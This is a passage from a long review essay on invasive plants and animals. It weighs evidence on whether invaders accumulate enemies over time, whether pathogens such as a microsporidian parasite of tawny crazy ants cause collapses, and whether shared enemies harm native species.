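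The introduced plants arrived between 1500 and 2000, and the team reports that arrival date had no effect on damage. But the printed estimate for the effect of introduction year on average damage is −3.15, with an interval from −5.95 to −0.60, which excludes zero. If the sign is right, later arrivals had less damage, as expected if release from enemies fades over time. The team relied on a Bayes factor of 0.01, which here strongly favours no effect. For the variation in damage between plants, the printed estimate lies outside its own interval, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. The sample is large enough to make the comparison between native and introduced plants convincing, but the test of arrival date is less reliable than the sample size suggests.

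### Resistance from the whole community

Enemies are one of several things that can hold back an introduced plant. Native plants also compete with it for light, water and nutrients. Biotic resistance is the combined effect of the resident community in reducing an invader's success. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 240 experiments on this effect. In each experiment, researchers grew introduced plants with and without some part of the native community, or in communities with many and few native species.

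The introduced plants did 0.77 standard deviations worse on average when the natives were present. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores and diseases above ground. The 35 studies of soil enemies showed no consistent effect, which makes the New Zealand soil results harder to generalise.

Sheppard and colleagues then compared resistance with residence time, which ranged from 6 to 523 years. Resistance weakened at first, then strengthened in plants that had been present for more than about 200 years. The statistical support for this curve is marginal. A curved model fitted better than a straight line at P = 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, but the direct test of the curved term gave P = 0.051. The team also tested six other factors, including habitat and the length of the experiment, and each extra test raises the odds that one will pass by chance. The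 average residence time was 146 years, so most of the data lie on the falling part of the curve and far fewer on the rise.

Even if the curve is real, it can't be attributed to enemies alone. Herbivores, pathogens and soil organisms accounted for 564 of the 1,468 observations on introduced plants (38 per cent), and the rest concerned competition and native diversity. The effect of time did not differ detectably between these mechanisms, but the data are so scattered that a real difference would be easy to miss. The falling part of the curve also contradicts a steady build-up of damage. If enemies accumulate from the beginning, resistance should strengthen in the first two centuries, unless the invader improves faster than its enemies do or competition weakens by more than resistance from enemies grows.

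Sheppard and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how resistance could weaken and then recover. In a simplified version with one kind of invader and one kind of native enemy, their equations are

I′ = rI(1 − I/K) − aIN

N′ = caIN − mN

I is the invader's density, N is its enemies' density, and a prime marks the rate of change. The invader grows at rate r up to a limit K, and enemies attack it at rate a. The enemies turn what they eat into offspring with efficiency c and die at rate m. Once both densities settle, the second equation gives I = m/(ca), so doubling the attack rate halves the invader's settled density.

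The full model contains 30 types of invader with different growth rates and 30 types of enemy with different attack rates. Fast-growing invaders take over early, which weakens resistance. The enemies start out rare, and those that attack hardest gradually replace the others, which lowers the invader's density again. Sheppard and colleagues give time in arbitrary units, so the model does not predict when this happens. Its enemies live only on the invader, unlike the generalists that gather on most introduced plants. It also leaves out competition, the strongest source of resistance in their data. The model makes the curve plausible but adds no evidence that the curve exists.

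### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team compared, as it did with counts of enemy species. Xirocostas and colleagues compared introduced plants with the same species in their native range, while the global survey mostly compared introduced plants with native ones. The global team suggests that the few native insects that start eating an introduced plant may eat a lot of it. In that case, the plant could have few enemy species but ordinary damage from the start, and gaining more enemy species later would change the damage little.

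Surveys of wild plants also mostly miss new arrivals, where release should be easiest to see. Only seven of the 172 introduced populations in the global survey belonged to species that had not fully established themselves, and most of the introductions it covered dated from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues studied plants in botanic gardens and found the most release in those that had not established themselves. Surveys that leave these plants out will find less change over time, because some of it happened before the period they cover.

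Differences in habitat can hide an effect of time or be mistaken for one. In *Enemy damage of exotic plant species is similar to that of natives*, Dostál, Allan and colleagues recorded nine types of damage, from powdery mildew to stem-boring insects, on 72 Czech populations of 12 introduced species. Both the variety and the amount of damage were greater on productive sites, probably because fast-growing plants put fewer resources into defence and have more nutritious leaves. So if the older introductions in a sample grow on poor soils and the recent ones on rich roadsides, the difference in soil could hide a real rise in damage with time since introduction.

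In 28 places where an introduced species grew beside a native of the same or a closely related genus, Dostál and colleagues found similar damage on both. The introduced plants had arrived between 1789 and 1960, so some had reached the native level of damage within about 50 years or had never been below it. Latitude, like soil, can outweigh the effect of time. In the global survey, average damage fell from 13 per cent at the equator to 2 per cent at 70 degrees.

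The tests that found no effect of time were also small. Treating each as a simple correlation across species gives a rough idea of how large an effect it could have detected. A correlation of 0.4 would mean time accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in release.

| Test | Species | Smallest correlation that would be significant | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
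| McGinn and colleagues, soil | 11 | 0.60 | about 22 per cent |
| Xirocostas and colleagues, leaves | 16 | 0.50 | about 33 per cent |
| Carpenter and Cappuccino, leaves | 35 | 0.33 | about 67 per cent |

If the true correlation were 0.4, there would be about a one in six chance that all three tests would miss it, so together they are some evidence against an effect that large, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. In the European records, introduction date alone accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variation in the number of enemy species, a correlation of about 0.19. If time explains damage no better than that, a test with 16 species would detect the effect about one time in ten, and a test with 35 species about one time in five. Xirocostas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to reveal some patterns, though it was large enough to show that species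 present for longer had spread further.

### How far damage follows the number of enemies

The evidence favours a modest average rise in damage over the first century or two, with large differences between species. The Michigan garden experiment is the strongest evidence because it held the site constant and repeated the measurements over three years. The New Zealand soil experiment and Hawkes's meta-analysis also support a rise, and most of the studies that found no effect were too small to rule out one of this size. But damage rises much less predictably than the number of enemy species, and no one has shown it growing nearly as fast as the number of recorded pathogens, which Mitchell and colleagues found rose sixfold over 360 years.

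The age of an invasion is a poor guide to how much its enemies now eat. The Czech introductions had reached native levels of damage, some within decades, but the European herbs in Australia still suffered less than a fifth of their home damage after more than a century. Age may be an especially poor guide for the plants people most want to control, since damage on the invasive species in Michigan did not rise detectably with age and the invaders on Moʻorea had the least damage of all.

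## Invaders that declined, and whether enemies were the cause

Damage to individual plants or animals controls an invader only if it makes the invader less common. Flory and Clay (2013), in *Pathogen accumulation and long-term dynamics of plant invasions*, proposed that pathogens can eventually do this. An invasive plant meets more pathogens as it grows densely and spreads into new areas. Pathogens from its old range also follow it, and native ones adapt to it. If enough build up, the invasion could slow, stop or reverse, and native plants could recover. They also proposed that the pathogens could instead spread from the invader to native plants and make the invasion worse. They called for field experiments, comparisons between species, and models to test both possibilities.

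To confirm that enemies caused a particular invader's decline, researchers have to show that its population fell, that an enemy harms it, and that it recovers when they remove the enemy. A decline alone could have many causes. Finding a harmful enemy in a declining population is better evidence, but a population weakened by drought or hunger may also pick up more disease. Removing the enemy tests whether it caused the decline. Researchers can also add the enemy to a healthy population, provided they monitor similar populations that they leave alone.

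### Japanese stiltgrass

Botanists first recorded Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*), an annual grass from Asia, in the United States in 1919. It became widespread and abundant from the late 1990s and now forms dense stands in more than 25 states, where it suppresses tree seedlings and other forest-floor plants. According to *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig and colleagues, 2020), ecologists knew of no pathogens on it until 2010, when they documented leaf-spot fungi of the genus *Bipolaris*. So the grass had roughly ninety years with little recorded disease.

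A team at the University of Florida and Indiana University then surveyed 81 stiltgrass populations in 18 states. An early account, *Emerging pathogens in Microstegium-invaded plant communities* (Stricker, Harmon and colleagues, 2014), reported eight species of the fungus *Bipolaris*, four of which also grew on native grasses nearby. Nobody had described the most common of the eight before. The team could not tell whether the fungi had come from Asia with the stiltgrass or moved onto it from native plants.

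In the 2014 conference report, the team said that a population's age did not explain how much disease it had, and concluded that pathogens do not accumulate with age in this grass. Their published paper, *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016), reports that pathogens did accumulate, and Goss and colleagues describe time since invasion as the main predictor of whether a population was infected. Both findings could be true if older populations are more likely to have the fungi but don't have worse leaf spots. The published analysis deserves more weight, but a result that reversed within two years probably depends on how the team measured disease and which other factors they included.

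The evidence that the fungi harm the grass is firmer. When researchers sprayed fungicide on plots in Indiana and West Virginia, stiltgrass there produced 33 to 39 per cent more biomass and set more seed than on unsprayed plots, which means the fungi had been reducing its growth by about a quarter. Fungicide also kills other leaf fungi that live on stiltgrass alongside *Bipolaris*, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

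A loss of this size could reverse an invasion only if the grass was barely growing to begin with. Suppose that each plant would leave R successors without the disease, given room to grow, and that the disease removes a share d of them. The population shrinks only if

R × (1 − d) < 1

With d at 28 per cent, the top of the range, a patch shrinks only if R is below 1.39. A patch that would otherwise have grown by more than 39 per cent a year keeps growing, but more slowly. An invader that would otherwise leave five successors per plant would need to lose more than 80 per cent of them to decline. This calculation assumes that seed output falls in proportion to biomass, and it ignores seeds that survive in the soil. Stiltgrass seeds can survive for more than three years, so a patch can recover from a single bad year.

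Native plants might still benefit if diseased stiltgrass competes with them less. Kendig, Svahnström and colleagues tested this in a greenhouse in *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass* (2021). They planted one native grass in each pot with 0, 2, 10, 50 or 100 stiltgrass plants and sprayed half the pots with spores of *Bipolaris gigantea*, one of the fungi common on stiltgrass. They repeated this for three native grasses, with four pots for each combination. The spores didn't make the stiltgrass smaller or change how much it held back any of the native grasses.

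This was a weak test of severe disease. The spray produced spots on about 8 per cent of stiltgrass leaves in the pots with the fewest plants, compared with about 40 per cent in the field. The pots are more useful for showing how hard it would be to free the natives from competition. Kendig and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the results:

native plant's weight = b ÷ (1 + a × D)

Here b is the weight the native reaches alone, D is the number of stiltgrass plants and a is the strength of competition, which averaged 2.08. With ten stiltgrass plants, the native reaches 1 ÷ 21.8, or 4.6 per cent, of b. If disease makes the stiltgrass 28 per cent smaller, and this has the same effect as removing 2.8 of the ten plants, the native reaches 6.3 per cent. The estimate of a is imprecise, but even at its lowest plausible value, 0.61, the native's weight rises only from 14 to 19 per cent of b. The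 first few stiltgrass plants cause most of the loss, so shrinking all ten by 28 per cent helps the native little.

The spores also affected the natives directly. When each species was grown alone, Virginia wild rye was about a third lighter after spraying, and deer-tongue grass was more than 50% heavier. Neither had visible spots, and the team could not explain why deer-tongue grass grew heavier.

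Small effects can add up over many years. In *Effects of pathogen accumulation on native-invasive plant interactions*, Kendig, Wojan and colleagues (2019) used field and greenhouse experiments in a model of stiltgrass competing with Virginia wild rye. Either species alone or both could persist in the model, depending on how well adult wild rye survived and how strongly the plants competed. Both were more likely to persist when infection reduced stiltgrass seed. The team concluded that the fungi could suppress the invasion if they did little harm to the native and adult natives survived well. It isn't clear that the fungi do little harm to wild rye, since the spores stunted it in the pots and stiltgrass growing nearby raised its infection rate by 15 per cent.

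Stiltgrass is the best-studied plant case, with fungi that harm it and experiments that removed them, but it has not declined overall. *Cultural Methods for the Control of the Invasive Japanese Stiltgrass*, published in 2026, still lists it among the most common invaders of American stream and wetland restoration sites. Some local populations may have thinned out, but the removal experiments measured only plant size and seed production, which does not show that a population shrinks with the fungi and recovers without them.

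### Garlic mustard, swallow-wort and giant hogweed

Three other plants have declined in places. Garlic mustard is a European herb that invades North American woodland, and its populations grow more slowly the longer a patch has existed. In southwestern Ohio, a powdery mildew reduces its survival or reproduction. The mildew can infect some native relatives, but Goss and colleagues report that it does them little harm because they reproduce earlier in the season. In one experiment, infected garlic mustard competed less strongly with a native plant. Kendig and colleagues looked for the same effect in stiltgrass and didn't find it.

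Nobody has yet connected the mildew to the slowing growth of old patches. To do that, researchers would have to keep the mildew off some old patches for several years and see whether their growth picked up. Garlic mustard may also have lost a chemical advantage over its neighbors. Its roots release chemicals that kill the fungi North American plants depend on for nutrients, though European fungi tolerate them. If American fungi became more tolerant over the years, or the plant came to make less of the chemicals, garlic mustard would lose that advantage even if it had no diseases.

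Pale swallow-wort (*Vincetoxicum rossicum*), a vine from Europe, has declined locally in eastern North America, and ecologists tested whether soil pathogens were the cause. *Temporal dynamics of plant-soil feedback and root-associated fungal communities* (2016) compares soil from 20 sites in Ontario: five invaded about 100 years earlier, five invaded for 50 to 60 years, five invaded for less than 12 years and five without the plant. The team grew swallow-wort in all the soils and sequenced the DNA of fungi in roots from the field. They expected plants to do worst in soil from the sites invaded longest, as the soil feedback results from New Zealand would suggest.

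Instead, soil organisms helped swallow-wort grow, regardless of how long ago the plant had arrived. The roots contained many known plant pathogens, but these were no more numerous or varied at the older sites. The team concluded that a heavy pathogen load need not lead to a decline. Five sites per period is a small sample, and the study did not cover leaf diseases or insects, either of which may explain the local losses. Still, pathogens had not built up as expected after a century.

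Giant hogweed, a plant brought from the Caucasus to western Europe in the nineteenth century, fits the hypothesis better. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* (Vestergård, Rønn and Ekelund, 2015) reviews a comparison of grasslands that hogweed had invaded at different times. Hogweed covered less ground at sites invaded longer ago. At first it reduced the number of native species and grassland productivity, but these effects had eased after about 30 years. Pot experiments suggested that soil pathogens explained part of the decline, either because more had built up or because the existing ones had become more harmful to hogweed.

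The ecologists did not remove the pathogens in the field to see whether hogweed came back. They also compared sites invaded for different lengths of time instead of following the same sites, so differences in mowing or grazing could explain part of the trend. Even if pathogens are the cause, the decline is local. Vestergård and colleagues still describe hogweed as a problem throughout Europe, so it can decline in one meadow while spreading to others.

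### Tawny crazy ants

The best evidence that an enemy can reverse an invasion comes from the tawny crazy ant (*Nylanderia fulva*), a South American species. Until the 2000s, Florida was the only US state with records of it, dating from the 1950s, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*. An outbreak appeared in Texas in 2002. The ants become so dense that columns several centimetres wide climb most tree trunks, and they eliminate most native ants. Workers from different nests don't fight. They move freely between nests and share food, so all the nests in an area form a single society, or supercolony.

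In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed 15 separate field populations of an invasive ant for up to nine years. They counted the ants with pitfall traps, which are small tubes sunk into the ground, and tested them for *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*. This microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi, lives inside its host's cells. Infected workers pass it to larvae while feeding them.

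Every infected population declined. Of the 13 populations that had the parasite at some point, eight disappeared and two more became scarce. From one year to the next, infected populations shrank by a median of 86 per cent, while uninfected ones grew by a median of 11 per cent. Infected populations usually went from very high numbers to local extinction in four to seven years.

Most of the loss came in winter. The ants nearly stop raising young between September and April, so the autumn's workers have to live until spring. In the laboratory, infected groups of ants collected in autumn and winter shrank to a quarter of their size in a median of 68 days, while uninfected groups took 207 days. Few infected workers would survive to raise the first young of spring. In the field, infected populations in spring were about one-sixtieth of their size the previous autumn, and they grew about 8.6-fold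 over the summer. Together, these changes leave 8.6 ÷ 59.7, or 14 per cent, of the starting number after a full year, which matches the 86 per cent loss. At that rate, a site with 1,000 ants per trap would have fewer than one per trap after four years.

LeBrun and colleagues then added the parasite to two populations. *Invading hordes of crazy ants may have finally met their kryptonite* (2022) describes how they put boxes of infected ants at Estero Llano Grande State Park in Texas and placed hot dogs around the exits to attract the local ants. In Austin, they released infected workers onto the ants' trails. The infection peaked across both study areas in about 200 days, and the ants were gone after 2.6 years at Estero and 2.0 years in Austin. Uninfected populations that the team followed for a similar period showed no overall decline, and none became scarce.

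Two sites are a small sample, and some ants at Estero already had light infections before the release, so part of the spread there may have been natural. The Austin site is cleaner evidence because the team had tested ants from 106 nests there over three years without finding the parasite. They did not test whether an infected population would recover if cured, but the collapse of a healthy population after they added the parasite is about as convincing. Native species have begun returning to Estero, although the published account gives no numbers.

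### Where the crazy ants' parasite came from

LeBrun and colleagues don't know how the parasite reached these ants. Biologists described it in 2015 from infected ants in Texas, Florida and St Croix in the US Virgin Islands, and nobody has recorded it in South America. The University of Texas paper *A new microsporidian is the first described pathogen of tawny crazy ants* reports that it is more closely related to parasites of stoneflies than to those of other ants, so it might have spread to crazy ants from a native insect. But biologists had described only four other microsporidians from ants, and a closer relative could easily live undiscovered in another ant species.

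The parasite could also have travelled with the ants. *Social immunity in a supercolonial invasive ant* calls it a specialist of the tawny crazy ant, and it occurs in widely separated places the ant has invaded. The infection rarely affects queens, so a queen carried to a new town with a few healthy workers could found a population without it, and the parasite would arrive later. This would fit the field records, in which six of eight uninfected populations acquired the parasite without any obvious introduction, 5 to 114 months after sampling began.

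If the parasite came from a native insect, a resident enemy caught up with the invader by gaining the ability to destroy it within a few decades. If it came from South America, an old enemy caught up by following its host from place to place, and no native species had to adapt. In either case, the ants declined mostly because of a single parasite, not because they gradually gathered many enemies.

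### Why a disease can wipe out ants but rarely plants

Parasites seldom drive their hosts to extinction, because infected hosts die or recover and the rest become harder to reach. The crazy ants' parasite infected nearly every nest before the number of ants had fallen much, so the decline came too late to slow its spread. LeBrun and colleagues attribute this to the ants' high density, genetic similarity and constant movement between nests. Ants moving between nests can carry the parasite from one nest to all the others, and because the ants are genetically similar, few are likely to have inherited resistance.

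Some crops have the same weakness. In 1970 much of the corn in the United States carried the same inherited trait, which made it vulnerable to a leaf fungus, and the country lost 15 per cent of the crop. Invasive plants are usually better protected, according to Goss and colleagues. They often come from several introductions, so they are more varied genetically. They grow in scattered patches among other species, and some of their seeds survive a bad year in the soil. Some also tolerate disease by regrowing what they lose. As a result, Goss and colleagues find few examples of pathogens regulating an invasive plant.

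White campion, a European wildflower that is invasive across much of North America, has a fungal disease spread by its pollinating insects. Botanists followed nearly 500 roadside populations in Virginia from 1989 to 1993, and the share with the disease stayed between 16 and 19 per cent. In the United States, Johnsongrass has kept the pathogens of its old range and gained new ones, yet it remains a problem weed in agriculture.

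### Argentine ants in New Zealand

Argentine ants also form supercolonies and are genetically similar, so we might expect a disease to spread among them just as fast. New Zealanders first detected them in Auckland in 1990, according to the thesis *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*. In 2011, Cooling, Hartley and colleagues checked 150 sites where people had recorded the ants between 1990 and 2008, for their 2012 paper *The widespread collapse of an invasive species*. The ants had vanished from 60 sites, and more than 30 of the others had only small populations, according to Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand*. The team estimated that populations survived for 14.1 years on average, with a plausible range of 12.9 to 15.3.

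The press release *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) said the finding could save millions of dollars on control. Scientists at Landcare Research, a New Zealand government research institute, disagreed in *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on*. They argued that surveyors using current methods have only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants where they are present. If those odds applied to the 2011 survey, the team would have missed ants at 60 to 75 of the 150 sites even if the ants were still at every site. They also pointed out that householders and pest controllers had removed some of the ants.

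Missed detections probably don't explain the whole result. The team also found sites where the ants were present but much reduced, and reported that communities of other ants had recovered after the collapses. Dense Argentine ants drive out most other species, so the recovery implies that Argentine ant numbers had fallen. But 40 per cent is probably too high an estimate of natural collapse, and nobody can say by how much without repeat visits.

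The evidence that an enemy was responsible is much weaker. The Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* reports that the researchers were unsure of the cause but suspected a pathogen such as a virus, reasoning that ants with little genetic variety would be vulnerable to disease. The crazy ants show that such a collapse can happen, but the survey did not identify a pathogen in the Argentine ants, so researchers have not been able to test the explanation by removing or adding one.

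### Rival explanations

Argentine ants may have run out of food. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* argues that invaders can eat their prey faster than it replaces itself and then decline. It cites a study of what Argentine ants eat at different stages of an invasion. At the invasion front they live mostly on other animals, but they eat less animal prey the longer they occupy a place, and eventually less than Argentine ants do in their native range. The study shows that the ants use up their prey, but not that they then die out. Researchers could test whether a lack of prey causes the decline by giving extra prey to some ageing populations and not to others.

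Plants can also worsen conditions for their own species. In the 2019 experiments, dead stiltgrass, which builds up as litter in dense stands, reduced the establishment of new stiltgrass by 28 per cent but that of Virginia wild rye by only 9 per cent. Stiltgrass could therefore lose ground to this native grass even without its leaf fungi. However, the fungi may survive in the litter, so the effects of litter and fungi would be hard to separate in the field.

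The invader may also evolve to be less harmful, as cane toads do by becoming smaller and less toxic. At the edge of an invasion, natural selection favours individuals that spread quickly, but in a crowded old patch it may favour traits that make the invader less dominant. Growing seed from old and young patches in a common garden would show whether the plants themselves had changed.

Native competitors can recover too. In the experiments that Sheppard and colleagues combined, competition held introduced plants back more than herbivores or diseases did. An invader may also succeed at first because it brought a disease that weakened a stronger native species. Once the disease died out or the natives became resistant, they could crowd out the invader. The invader's decline would then follow the loss of a pathogen, which is the opposite of what Flory and Clay proposed.

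| Invader | Has it declined? | Is there a harmful enemy? | Have researchers removed or added the enemy? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese stiltgrass | Not generally | Yes, leaf fungi | Yes, fungicide increased growth and seed | Its own litter, where it thins out |
| Garlic mustard | Yes, in older patches | Yes, a mildew in Ohio | Not at the scale of a population | Weaker effect of its root chemicals |
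| Pale swallow-wort | In some places | None that increased with time | Only in pots, where soil organisms helped it | Unknown |
| Giant hogweed | Yes, at older sites | Probably, in the soil | Only in pots | Differences between old and new sites |
| Tawny crazy ant | Yes, often to local extinction | Yes, a microsporidian | Yes, added at two sites | None that fits the experiment |
| Argentine ant in New Zealand | Probably | None identified | No | Exhausted prey, pest control, missed ants |

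### How common declines are

Some invasive populations grow explosively and then fall steeply, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. Collapses have occurred in invasive plants, insects, molluscs, birds, mammals and amphibians, but LeBrun and colleagues say that they are rare and that their causes are usually unknown. LeBrun and colleagues call for clear definitions and large, long-term datasets, citing a 2017 review by Strayer and colleagues on how ecologists should define boom and bust. Without such definitions and data, nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of invasions end in a bust.

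Random variation in a population can easily be mistaken for a bust. Suppose an ecologist counts an insect population every year for ten years, and its numbers vary at random around a constant level. The highest count is equally likely to fall in any year, so there is a nine in ten chance that it comes before the last one. Comparing that peak with a later count would then show a decline, even though the long-run level hasn't changed. Real populations vary enough for this to matter. Among the uninfected crazy ants, a quarter of year-to-year changes were drops of 35 per cent or more. Lists of known infestations have a similar problem, because people tend to report ants when they are abundant, and a population first recorded near its peak is likely to be smaller on the next visit.

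Published cases probably also overstate how often invaders decline, since a collapse attracts more study than a stable population. Ecologists looked for pathogens in swallow-wort partly because it was already disappearing from some places. But some collapses go unrecorded because nobody returns to an infestation after the first complaints. *Susceptibility of non-native invasive plants to novel pathogen attack*, a review of diseases on invasive plants, notes that most reports cover a single species and that ecologists cannot yet predict which invaders will acquire damaging pathogens.

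This makes waiting for a natural collapse a poor way to manage an invader. LeBrun and colleagues argue for finding the cause of a collapse and using it, rather than doing nothing about species prone to boom and bust, as some people have suggested. New Zealand's Department of Conservation still treats the Argentine ant as a serious threat and advises people to poison it. Even among the crazy ants, two of the eight initially uninfected populations never acquired the parasite during the study, and another took more than nine years to acquire it.

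## When an invader's enemies harm native species more

Flory and Clay also thought that an invader's pathogens might spread to native plants and make the invasion worse. Ian Dickie, Warwick Allen and Lauren Waller, ecologists working in New Zealand, argue in *When the novelty wears off* that this probably happens with most widespread invaders that grow fast and densely. If they are right, gathering enemies can help an invader and may increasingly harm its native neighbours.

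### Fast growth and shared enemies

Successful invaders tend to be fast-growing plants with thin leaves, and may put little into the chemical defences that slower plants rely on. Generalist insects and fungi do well on such plants and multiply as the invader spreads. The invader loses a lot of tissue but replaces it quickly. The same enemies attack native plants nearby, many of which grow too slowly to make up the loss. Ecologists call this apparent competition because the native species declines when the invader arrives, as if the two were competing for light or water, even though they may share only an enemy.

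The shared enemy may be foreign or native. Some ecologists use "spillover" only for enemies that arrived with the invader, and "spillback" for native enemies that multiply on the invader and then attack native hosts in greater numbers. Dickie and colleagues use "spillover" for both.

### A model of two plants and one enemy

Dickie and colleagues illustrate their argument with a Lotka–Volterra model, the standard type for predators and prey. In the model, a native plant lives alongside its enemies until an invader arrives. The invader grows faster than the native, but the habitat can hold fewer invaders than natives. Although the two plants don't compete, the enemies multiply on the invader, and the native population falls steeply.

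The team published the model as a computer program and printed its results as a graph. The simplest standard equations that fit their description are

I′ = rI(1 − I/K) − aIE

V′ = sV(1 − V/L) − bVE

E′ = cE(aI + bV) − mE

These are the simplified equations of Sheppard and colleagues with a native plant added and the enemies' density written as E. The native has density V and grows at rate s up to a limit L, and the enemies attack it at rate b. The other symbols mean the same as before. For the invader, r is the growth rate, K is the limit and a is the attack rate.

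Suppose the invader and the enemies have settled at steady densities and the native is rare. The invader's growth must then balance its losses, so aE = r(1 − I/K). The rare native has plenty of room, so it grows at rate s and loses bE. If the enemies attack both plants at the same rate, bE equals aE, and the native increases only if

s > r(1 − I/K)

In an example with invented numbers, the invader's growth rate is 1.0 a year, the native's is 0.4, and the invader's density is a fifth of its limit. The native then loses 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 a year to enemies and gains only 0.4, so its numbers fall by about a third every year.

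Suppose the habitat could hold 100 invaders or 200 natives, and the enemies need 20 plants of either kind to keep up their own numbers. Before the invader arrives, the native settles at 20 plants and loses plants to enemies at a rate of 0.36 a year, which it can just replace. The invader can support 2.2 times as many enemies, which is more than the native can survive. A native that grew almost as fast as the invader, at 0.9 a year, would survive but would fall from 20 plants to about seven.

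In this example the enemies control the invader, holding it at a fifth of its limit, but they still eliminate the native. Controlling an invader therefore doesn't guarantee that native species recover. The invader's tolerance of its enemies makes things worse for the native. If each enemy slowed the invader's growth half as much while feeding on it just as well, there would be twice as many enemies at the same density of invaders.

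The model assumes that neither plant evolves, nothing eats the enemies, and the enemies live equally well on both plants. It shows that a shared enemy can remove a native plant even if the plants don't compete, but not how often this happens.

### Insects in 160 pots

Dickie, Allen and Waller had earlier tested parts of this argument with colleagues in a large experiment, described in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (Allen, Waller and colleagues, 2021). They planted eight species in each of 160 steel pots of 125 litres, using 20 mixtures that ranged from all native to all introduced. The mixtures were drawn from 19 native and 20 introduced plants of New Zealand grassland. The researchers put a mesh cage over every pot and added plant-eating insects to half. Twenty herbivore species established, seven native and 13 introduced, and most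 fed on many kinds of plant.

*Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* reports eight surveys of the plants in a year. For insects that moved around a lot or fed underground, the team identified the food plants from DNA in the insects' vomit and droppings. The insects fed on introduced plants in 961 of 2,876 possible pairings (33 per cent) and on native plants in 646 of 2,652 (24 per cent). The team's statistical model estimated a larger difference, of more than double. Each herbivore species also reached 72 per cent more biomass on introduced plants. This may simply be because the introduced plants were larger, since the weight of insects per gram of plant was about the same on both.

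Adding insects to the pots reduced the biomass of introduced plants by 31 per cent but did not change the total biomass of native plants. Both groups lost about 20 per cent of their biomass above ground, so the difference came from the roots. The larvae of a native beetle, the New Zealand grass grub, eat roots and probably did much of the damage there. Chewing insects had removed only 4.3 per cent of leaf tissue on average, so a survey of leaf damage like those by Xirocostas and colleagues would have missed most of the harm. Despite these losses, introduced plants made up a larger share of the biomass than of the planting, with or without added insects.

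Allen and colleagues also calculated each plant's potential for apparent competition, which depends on how many of its insects also feed on its neighbours. It was 14 times as high for introduced plants as for native ones. But plants that shared more insects with their neighbours did not have more leaf damage. They were smaller, but if the shared insects were the cause, this relationship should have differed between pots with and without added insects, and it did not differ significantly. So the introduced plants gathered generalist insects and outgrew the damage, as Dickie and colleagues later argued, but the team found no sign that these insects harmed the neighbouring plants.

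A year may have been too short for that harm to appear, and the cages had fewer kinds of insect than a real grassland. The introduced plants included six legumes, which often have palatable leaves, while the native plants included only one. Allen and colleagues concluded that generalist invertebrates are unlikely to play a significant part in plant invasions, directly or indirectly.

Researchers had already used the same pots to study the carbon cycle. *Biotic interactions drive ecosystem responses to exotic plant invaders* (2020) reports that interactions with soil organisms and herbivores most strongly drove the introduced plants' effects, particularly on how fast carbon turned over in the soil. An invader's enemies and partners may therefore change a habitat even where they do no visible harm to native plants.

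### Soil fungi in mixed communities

The main evidence that shared enemies harm native plants comes from soil fungi. Waller, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric sharing of generalist pathogens between exotic and native plants*, grew native and introduced plants alone and in 80 eight-species communities, which ranged from entirely native to entirely introduced. They sequenced the fungi in the roots of the community plants and kept only those that a reference database lists as probable or highly probable pathogens.

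*Asymmetric sharing of generalist pathogens between exotic and native plants* reports that introduced plants outperformed native ones in communities, even though generalist pathogens made up a larger share of the introduced plants' root fungi. Native plants competed less well against introduced ones when the two groups shared more pathogens. Dickie and colleagues add that invaders seemed to suffer more from their own soil when they grew alone than in communities. When an invader grows among native plants, its enemies could have a neutral or even positive overall effect on it.

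Enemies that harm an invader can still help it if they harm its competitors more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soil fungi reduce an invader's growth by 30 per cent and a native's by 60 per cent when each grows alone. When the two grow together, the invader also gains some of the light and water that the stunted native no longer uses, which may more than make up for its own loss. A soil feedback test with one species per pot would measure the invader's loss but not this gain.

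The link between shared pathogens and weaker natives is a correlation, though. Native plants that are losing out to the invader for some other reason may pick up more of its fungi because they are already weak, or because its roots surround them. A fungus the database lists as a probable pathogen may also not harm a particular plant.

In *Negative plant-soil feedbacks disproportionally affect dominant plants, facilitating coexistence in plant communities* (2023), Goossens, Minden and colleagues also compared plants grown in single-species pots with plants grown in communities, and found that the pot results poorly predicted how plants fared in communities. But in their communities the dominant species suffered more from the soil than the others did, which should help the weaker species survive. Soil feedback also did not consistently explain how strongly invasive plants competed. Both experiments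 suggest that researchers should test soil organisms in mixed communities, but their results differ on which plants those organisms favour.

### When an invader and its neighbours share a fungus

Invasive and native plants often carry the same fungi. Visscher, Allen and Dickie (2021), in *Native and exotic grasses share generalist foliar fungi*, found this on the leaves of grasses in the New Zealand high country. A shared fungus helps the invader if it harms the native plant more, and this varies from case to case.

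*Chromolaena odorata*, one of the world's worst tropical weeds, appears to benefit from a native soil fungus. In *Exotic invasive plant accumulates native soil pathogens which inhibit native plants*, Mangla, Inderjit and Callaway studied soil from beneath the weed in the Western Ghats of India. The soil contained high concentrations of a native *Fusarium*, a fungus that attacks many plants, and the soil inhibited species that already grew in the region. This is a case of spillback, since the fungus was there before the weed.

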